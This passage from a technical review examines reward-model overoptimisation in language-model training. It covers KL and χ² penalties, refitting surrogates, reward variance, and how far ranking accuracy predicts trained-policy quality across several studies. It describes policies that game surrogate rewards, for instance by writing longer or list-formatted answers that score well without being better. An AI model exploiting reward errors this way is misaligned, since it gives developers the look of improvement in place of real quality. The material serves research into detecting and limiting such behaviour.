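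For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend measuring changes in the situations a policy reaches, not just in the actions it takes in them. In a simulator of insulin treatment, making every dose slightly smaller barely changes each action, but it eventually moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The two measures are the same when a chatbot writes a single reply.

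The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in each environment's own units. Higher is better. The last column shows results with a penalty on changes in both situations and actions.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
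| Insulin treatment (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

In all four environments, training without a penalty was much worse than not training. The usual KL penalty prevented most of the damage, but in two environments it brought no improvement or almost none. For the chatbot, the choice between KL and χ² made little difference. These results use the best strength for each penalty, which the researchers chose using the true reward. Developers without access to the true reward would have to choose the strength another way.

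A penalty limits the damage from a surrogate's errors without correcting them. In the OpenAI experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward reached at a given distance from the starting policy. It had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training earlier, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends this approach by training the policy against a set of possible rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one, rather than against a single surrogate.

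### Refitting on new outputs

Developers can also correct the surrogate's errors that the policy has exposed by refitting it to new judgements of the current policy's outputs. The new dataset may contain many examples of outputs that were rare in the first.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* estimates the benefit from its curve for reinforcement learning. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds and the coefficients stay the same, refitting adds

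β d log k

to the final gold reward. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd, so the benefit of each round shrinks. The estimate leaves α unchanged, which means that refitting doesn't recover the reward lost to ordinary noise.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model judged new pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. Overoptimisation declined as the surrogates came closer to the gold model, but a small amount remained after the fourth round under every design tested. For most designs, the gains shrank after the third round, in line with the earlier estimate.

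Fitting each new surrogate to the comparisons from all the rounds worked much better than using only the latest comparisons or a sample of fixed size. A surrogate fitted only to new outputs may stop penalising the faults of old ones. Restarting each round of policy training from the original policy was reliable, but policies that carried on from an earlier round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, even when the surrogate had improved.

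*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a surrogate repaired with feedback is not hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. This means the best policy for the repaired surrogate earns at least as much true reward as the base policy, though it may still earn far less than the best possible policy.

### A perfect order can still teach slowly

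All the failures so far come from ranking errors, but Razin and colleagues identified a problem that affects even a surrogate that ranks everything correctly.

Consider a simple policy with one adjustable number for each output, where a higher number makes the output more likely. A step of reinforcement learning changes the number for output y in proportion to

π(y | x) × (s(x, y) − s̄)

where s̄ is the policy's average surrogate reward. Suppose three outputs are equally likely. If their scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, the change for the best one is 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.17. If their scores are 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, it is 0.0033, or 50 times smaller, although the order is the same. A high score on a very unlikely output doesn't help much either, because the formula multiplies it by a tiny probability.

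The quantity that matters is therefore the reward variance, the spread of surrogate rewards over the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

so dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by 10. The theorem covers language models that choose each word from a probability distribution in the usual way. It assumes exact gradients and very small training steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples.

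They also proved, for the simple policy described above, that a perfectly accurate surrogate can improve the policy arbitrarily slowly, while an almost completely inaccurate one can improve it quickly. The inaccurate surrogate can score one good output much higher than the others and rank the rest backwards. With 3,000 outputs, it would rank only 0.07% of pairs correctly and have a rho of −0.998, yet the policy would learn to produce that good output.

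A third theorem shows that which of two surrogates is better depends on the starting policy. A surrogate may give clearly different scores to the outputs that one policy tends to produce but nearly equal scores to those of another, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

Best-of-n selection is an exception, because it uses only the order of the scores.

### The experiments on reward variance

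Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on five ordinary reward models and treated a sixth, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. The five differed in their mix of training pairs from the starting policy (on-policy) and from an existing dataset of other models' responses (off-policy). The researchers also changed ArmoRM's scores to create a surrogate with the same order but little spread. They put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing them.

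| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy, on-policy pairs | Accuracy, off-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy training pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, little spread | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The surrogate whose ranking perfectly matched the true reward's raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate surrogates did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one of the learned surrogates worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned surrogates and sometimes fell.

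After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward across the six surrogates. The correlation was −0.28 for on-policy accuracy and −0.51 for off-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

The experiment used only six surrogates, and its negative result for on-policy accuracy depends heavily on the artificial one. The five ordinary reward models fall in exactly the same order by variance as by on-policy accuracy, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. The evidence that variance matters in its own right comes from the theory, the artificial surrogate and the slow start of training on the ground truth.

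In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models. The best reward model depended on the starting policy. The one with the highest variance always produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match. High variance speeds up training on the surrogate reward, whether or not that training improves the true reward.

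Multiplying all the rewards by a constant increases the variance but doesn't solve the problem. When the differences between outputs are small, random error can dominate the estimated gradient, and multiplying the rewards enlarges the error along with the differences. In preliminary tests, rescaling did not change the results. Razin and colleagues suggest drawing more outputs per prompt to improve the estimates, or fitting the reward model with a larger margin between good and bad outputs. They did not establish which method works best.

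### Measuring on the policy's own outputs

The same table shows that accuracy on other systems' outputs can be misleading. Of the five reward models, the one fitted only to the existing dataset had the highest off-policy accuracy, 76.2%, but the lowest accuracy on pairs from the policy it was used to train. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) likewise reports only a weak relationship between accuracy and the trained policy's performance, and finds that the relationship depends on how researchers measure accuracy.

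Testing the surrogate on the policy's own outputs exposes errors that affect training and shows how much the surrogate's scores vary on those outputs. But a test on the starting policy reveals little about the outputs that appear after long training, so developers have to repeat the test as the policy changes.

A low correlation can be hard to interpret late in training, when the policy's outputs are similar in quality. A more direct check is to ask judges whether they prefer the new policy's outputs to the starting policy's. With 400 independent comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large decline. But a test on 400 responses has a 96% chance of missing a disastrous failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses.

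## How well do ranking scores predict the trained policy in experiments?

Reward models that do better on ranking tests usually train better policies, but the relationship is loose and sometimes almost disappears. In the experiments below, the correlation between ranking accuracy and the quality of the trained policy ranges from below zero to 0.77.

To measure the correlation between ranking scores and policy performance, researchers score several surrogates on how well they rank outputs, train a policy on each one, and compare the policies by the ground-truth reward. Each surrogate needs its own training run, so the studies are small, using six to thirteen surrogates.

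### Ten reward models with different amounts of label noise

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues fitted ten copies of an 8-billion-parameter language model to about 105,000 comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each copy. They treated each model in turn as the ground truth and the other nine as surrogates, which gave 90 pairs.

For each pair, they measured how much of the possible improvement the surrogate achieved:

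(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π\*) − J(π₀))

Here J is a policy's average true reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy trained on the surrogate, and π\* is the policy trained on the true reward with the same settings. A value of 1 means the surrogate worked as well as the true reward, and a negative value means training on the surrogate made the policy worse.

The researchers optimised the policy with best-of-n selection from 1,280 responses and, separately, with PPO (proximal policy optimisation) without a KL penalty. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Accuracy on RewardBench correlated with the outcome under both best-of-n (rho = 0.75) and PPO (rho = 0.61), but surrogates with similar accuracy still led to quite different outcomes.

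They also checked where the policy from the most accurate surrogate ranked among the nine. They scored this choice 1 if its policy was the best, 1/2 if it was second best, 1/3 if it was third, and so on. The average score was 0.63 under best-of-n and 0.52 under PPO, compared with 0.31 for a surrogate picked at random. Choosing by accuracy was therefore much better than guessing, but under PPO it scored only about as well as always getting the second-best policy.

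These correlations are noisy. In a later comparison of KL penalties, the same reward models gave a rho of 0.48 for PPO without a penalty, instead of the earlier 0.61. A moderate penalty raised it to 0.67, perhaps because training became more stable.

### What to put in the test

Wen and colleagues sorted many responses to each prompt by true reward and built tests from different parts of the ranking. The most predictive tests compared middling responses with poor ones for best-of-n, and top responses with middling ones for PPO.

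The researchers attribute this to PPO optimising harder, so that the policy chooses among better responses. Best-of-1,280 moves the policy by a KL divergence of about 6.2 and can only return responses that the starting policy already writes. PPO without a penalty has no such limit. This supports Zhang and colleagues' argument that the top of the ranking matters most under strong optimisation.

The next experiment used five responses per prompt and compared several measures. The table shows the rho between each measure and the outcome.

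| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy, five responses per prompt | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| NDCG | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| True reward of the surrogate's top choice | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| Calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Calibration error predicted almost nothing about the trained policy. It measures the gap between the win probabilities implied by the surrogate's scores and the actual win rates. The ranking measures predicted nearly equally well, and the differences between them were no larger than the variation from one sample of test responses to another. NDCG's emphasis on the top of the list didn't help here, because the best of only five ordinary responses per prompt is rarely exceptional.

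Using five responses per prompt instead of two improved the prediction slightly. For a fixed total number of responses, more responses per prompt generally worked better than more prompts, especially in small tests. But ranking five responses takes more comparisons. When the number of comparisons by a simulated noisy judge was fixed instead, extra responses still helped to predict best-of-n outcomes but made no significant difference for PPO.

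The choice of prompts also affected how well accuracy predicted the outcome. Under best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rho of 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics, while accuracy on other types of prompt had a rho of only 0.24 to 0.34. Under PPO, even accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rho of only 0.15 with that outcome. This may be because training on one type of prompt affects the policy's responses to others.

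Drawing all the test responses from the policy itself did not consistently improve prediction. Compared with using RewardBench's original responses, it lowered rho from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n but raised it from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. The quality of the test responses mattered more than which model wrote them.

### Why equal accuracy can lead to different outcomes

If a surrogate were simply the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, its accuracy would determine how much of the gain in surrogate reward was real. For accuracy a, the real share would be

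sin²(π(a − ½))

where π is the number 3.14. The share is half at 75% accuracy and about 90% at 90% accuracy. Wen and colleagues compared this kind of prediction with their best-of-n results and found clear exceptions. With one model as the truth, the true reward hardly fell as selection became stronger. With another, it fell for nearly every surrogate, even at similar levels of accuracy. As in the OpenAI experiments, the surrogates' errors were therefore not just independent noise.

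Another reason, according to Shang and colleagues, is that accuracy treats all ranking errors as equally bad, even though they affect training differently. They classify the errors as harmful, benign or beneficial.

Suppose a prompt has one excellent response with a true reward of 1, one mediocre response with 0.8, and many bad responses with −1. The policy writes the excellent response 1% of the time, the mediocre one 19% and a bad one 80%, so its average reward is −0.64.

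- A harmful error would be to score a bad response above the excellent one. The policy could then learn to write the bad response.
- A benign error would be to score one bad response at −0.9 instead of −1. Its score is still below average, so training generally makes it less likely anyway.
- A beneficial error would be to score the mediocre response at −1. The policy would then learn to write the excellent one sooner.

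The beneficial error helps because each training step favours responses that are already common. In the simple policy from the previous section, the change for a response is proportional to its probability times the difference between its score and the average. With the true rewards, this is 0.19 × 1.44 = 0.27 for the mediocre response and 0.01 × 1.64 = 0.016 for the excellent one. The policy soon writes the mediocre response almost every time, which brings the average reward close to 0.8. The excellent response is then rarer than before, and its advantage is only 0.2. If the surrogate instead scores the mediocre response at −1, only the excellent response becomes more likely.

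Shang and colleagues proved that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the excellent response is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes exact gradients, a single prompt and unrelated internal representations of the responses. If the mediocre and excellent responses have similar representations, learning one can help the policy learn the other.

The effect also appeared in a small language model learning to follow two formatting instructions at once. When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, giving half credit for each could teach it only the easier one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach it both. This did not always happen, and in some cases the model learned both instructions with half credit but failed to learn both without it.

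### Accuracy adjusted for harm

Shang and colleagues used this theory to adjust ranking accuracy. Their harm-aware version counts a comparison as correct if

s(rejected) < max(s(preferred), s̄)

where s̄ is the policy's average surrogate reward for the prompt. If s̄ is −0.2 and the surrogate scores the preferred response −0.9 and the rejected one −0.7, the order is wrong but the error doesn't count, because training would make both responses less likely. This has a drawback. If the preferred response was the best one available, scoring it below average does real harm, which the adjusted measure misses.

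The researchers trained each of four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, three times on each of 13 reward models, for 156 runs in total. They used a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher correlation (rho) with the gain in true reward than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by harm-aware accuracy usually lost less true reward. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

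Even the better measure had a rho below 0.4, and some correlations were negative, even though the researchers measured accuracy on the same prompts used for training. Accuracy on a public benchmark, RewardBench 2, predicted the outcomes considerably less well. The researchers suggest that rankings may contain too little information about the true reward for any measure based only on them to be reliable.

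### Tests against human votes

The nine-model experiment by Frick and colleagues is closer to practice, because people judged the trained policies. For each of 8,000 prompts, a language model generated 16 responses. For each reward model, the researchers used the response it ranked highest as the preferred one and took the rejected one from a random position in its ranking. They then trained a policy on these pairs with direct preference optimisation.

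They tested 12 measures, seven on human votes and five on problems with checkable answers. Accuracy on human votes best predicted the trained policies' results, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average. They suggest this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any category. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the policies' results for these nine strong reward models.

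The poor showing of rho over the 20 language models doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues, who calculated rho over responses to the same prompt.

The nine policies were close in quality, with ratings from 1172 to 1216, or about a 56% win rate for the best against the worst. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement over the untrained model, which was rated 1178. With only nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. This correlation was also the best result among many combinations of measures and categories, so it is probably an overestimate.

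### A harder benchmark

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder ranking test. For most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A reward model with an independent 90% chance of beating each incorrect response would pass only 73% of the time. The test checks whether the highest-scoring response, which best-of-four selection would pick, is correct. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased requests from real users, which reduces the chance that a reward model was trained on them.

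The benchmark also includes questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on these if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. Ordinary accuracy doesn't measure the gap or the spread.

Malik and colleagues report a strong correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-n performance. For PPO, they describe the scores only as a helpful signal. Policies could do much worse when the reward model came from a different family of language models than the policy. The highest-scoring reward model was therefore not always the best to train with. Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model depends on the starting policy.

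*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar result from training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. RewardBench scores broadly tracked the quality of the reward models, but higher-scoring reward models didn't always produce better policies. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy gained reward partly by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter one, its answer length was much more stable, and its accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3% higher.

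### An NDCG of 0.92 beside a rho of 0.26

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. Each of the 2,830 pairs contains two good responses, only one of which meets the user's own criteria. The researchers then used six reward models for best-of-16 selection and for PPO training of a small language model. Another language model judged the results against the users' criteria.

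The table ranks the reward models by their accuracy on the benchmark and by the results they produced.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Rank by accuracy | Rank by best-of-16 | Rank by PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 6 | 2 | 2 |

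For best-of-16, the squared differences in rank add up to 26, so rho is 1 − (6 × 26)/210 = 0.26. About a third of random orders would have a rho at least that high. Yet the NDCG for the same two rankings is 0.92.

The difference comes from the steep gain, 2^y − 1, which gives the six reward models credits of 63, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1. The perfect order has a DCG of 94.6, and the best reward model contributes 63 of that. Any order that starts with the best reward model has an NDCG of at least 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse. A random order has a one-in-six chance of starting with the best one, and random orders average 0.70. So the NDCG of 0.92 shows only that the benchmark identified the best of the six.

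Under PPO, rho was 0.37 and NDCG was 0.93. The evidence is too weak to support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. They report narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, but these don't reduce the uncertainty in a correlation across six models.

InternLM2 1.8B is an exception. Its accuracy was only slightly better than chance, yet PPO training on it raised the policy's average score from 0.14 to 0.33. InternLM2 20B was more accurate, but training on it lowered the score to 0.08. Training had no KL penalty, so errors that rarely showed up in best-of-16 selection may have affected PPO much more.

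### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, studied generative reward models that choose between two responses. Two of these models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, differed in accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. A policy trained on Qwen3-14B's verdicts improved steadily, but the performance of one trained on RRM-32B's verdicts collapsed even though the surrogate reward kept rising.

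The judges differed in how often they chose the better reply for a wrong reason. RRM-32B gave a wrong reason for 37% to 62% of its correct choices, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and a judge correctly picks the more sympathetic reply, but does so because it contains a bulleted list. A policy trained with such a judge may learn to write lists instead of being sympathetic.

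Lai and colleagues therefore counted a judgement as correct only if both the choice and the reason were right. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, checked the reasons against reference explanations. Across seven judges, the correlation with the policies' average performance was only 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy on the choice alone, but 0.92 to 0.96 for the stricter score.

Much of this contrast comes from RRM-32B. Among the other six judges, the correlations would be 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Checking reasons still looks useful, but its advantage is much smaller. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations, so the score may partly measure how closely a judge's reasoning resembles Gemini's.

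In one training experiment, rewarding a 14-billion-parameter judge only for correct choices raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct choices with wrong reasons also rose, from 40% to 47%. Training that also rewarded correct reasons lowered that share to 29%. The policy trained with the resulting judge averaged 61.7 across eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for the policy trained with the judge rewarded only for correct choices.

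### Why the studies disagree

The table shows the correlation between ordinary ranking accuracy and the final result in each study.

| Study | Surrogates | Source of the truth | Optimisation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Another of the reward models | Best-of-1,280 | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Another of the reward models | PPO, no penalty | 0.61 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | A separate reward model | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
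| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Human votes | Direct preference optimisation | 0.77 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | A language model with users' criteria | Best-of-16 | 0.26 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | A language model with users' criteria | PPO, no penalty | 0.37 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Average of eight benchmarks | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 |

The two highest figures come from studies in which the accuracy test and the final evaluation used the same kind of judgement. Wen and colleagues used the same reward model for both, and Frick and colleagues used votes from the same website. Lai and colleagues measured accuracy on preferences between responses, but their final evaluation included mathematics and programming problems, and a reward model can predict people's preferences well without making a policy better at mathematics.

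The surrogates' errors also differed. Wen and colleagues' reward models shared an architecture and a dataset and differed only in label noise, so a more accurate model was probably better in most respects. Reward models from different developers may have different weaknesses, such as a preference for long answers, which a single accuracy score doesn't show. Wen and colleagues also found that accuracy predicted best-of-n results less well when reward models were fitted to different portions of a dataset than when they were built on different language models but fitted to the same data.

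Reducing label noise seems to help the policy. In *CleanRM* (2026), every method of correcting for noisy labels produced safer policies than uncorrected training. For one policy, one of these methods raised the score on a standard safety test from 0.665 to 0.705, and another raised it to 0.727.

Stronger optimisation usually makes outcomes harder to predict. Best-of-n chooses among responses sampled from the starting policy, and Frick and colleagues trained on a fixed set of such responses. Reinforcement learning keeps producing new responses, including some unlike anything in the test. Ma and colleagues' PPO results are an exception, but the difference between 0.26 and 0.37 is meaningless with only six reward models.

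A narrow range of accuracy also lowers the correlation. Suppose the correlation is 0.75 for a varied group of surrogates. If researchers select a group with a third of the spread in accuracy, and the other influences on the outcome stay the same, the correlation falls to about 0.35. Lai and colleagues' judges had accuracies between 73% and 76% on one benchmark, so other differences between the judges could easily have mattered more. A narrow range doesn't explain Shang and colleagues' result, because they deliberately chose reward models with a wide range of scores.

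Finally, some of the disagreement may be due to chance. A correlation of 0.3 across 13 surrogates has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.3 to 0.7, and a correlation of 0.37 across seven has one of about −0.5 to 0.9. Both intervals overlap widely with the interval for Frick and colleagues' 0.77.

### Checks before training on a surrogate

The test should use prompts like those in training, with about five responses to each, including some better than the policy usually writes. These better responses matter most if the developers plan to use reinforcement learning. The person or program that will judge the trained policy should also judge the test responses.

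Rho, tau and accuracy are about equally informative if developers calculate them within each prompt. Reporting the average true reward of the surrogate's top choice is also useful, as is comparing every score with that of a random order. Small differences in scores are not a good reason to choose one surrogate over another. With 2,000 independent comparisons, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about one percentage point, and the studies above found large differences between policies even when accuracy was nearly equal.

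Developers should look at the results for each type of prompt, especially the weakest results. They should check whether the surrogate prefers longer or more heavily formatted answers when the quality is the same. If it writes explanations, someone should check whether they identify the real difference between the responses. The surrogate's scores should also vary enough across the policy's own responses to provide a useful training signal.

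The next step is a best-of-n trial with the actual policy. Developers use each surrogate to select the best of, say, 4, 16 and 64 responses, and the final judge evaluates the selected responses. If quality stops improving as n grows, stronger optimisation is risky. The trial takes far less compute than a full training run and may predict its result better than a benchmark. In Ma and colleagues' data, the ranking of the six reward models by best-of-16 results correlated with their ranking by PPO results at a rho of 0.94, compared with 0.37 for benchmark accuracy.

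That trial can't show how far it is safe to train. All six reward models improved the results of best-of-16 selection, but PPO training with two of them made the policy worse than it was before. Developers therefore also need to do short training runs with the two or three most promising surrogates. The final judge should compare new responses with the starting policy's at regular intervals, so that developers can stop when true quality levels off, even if the surrogate reward is still rising.
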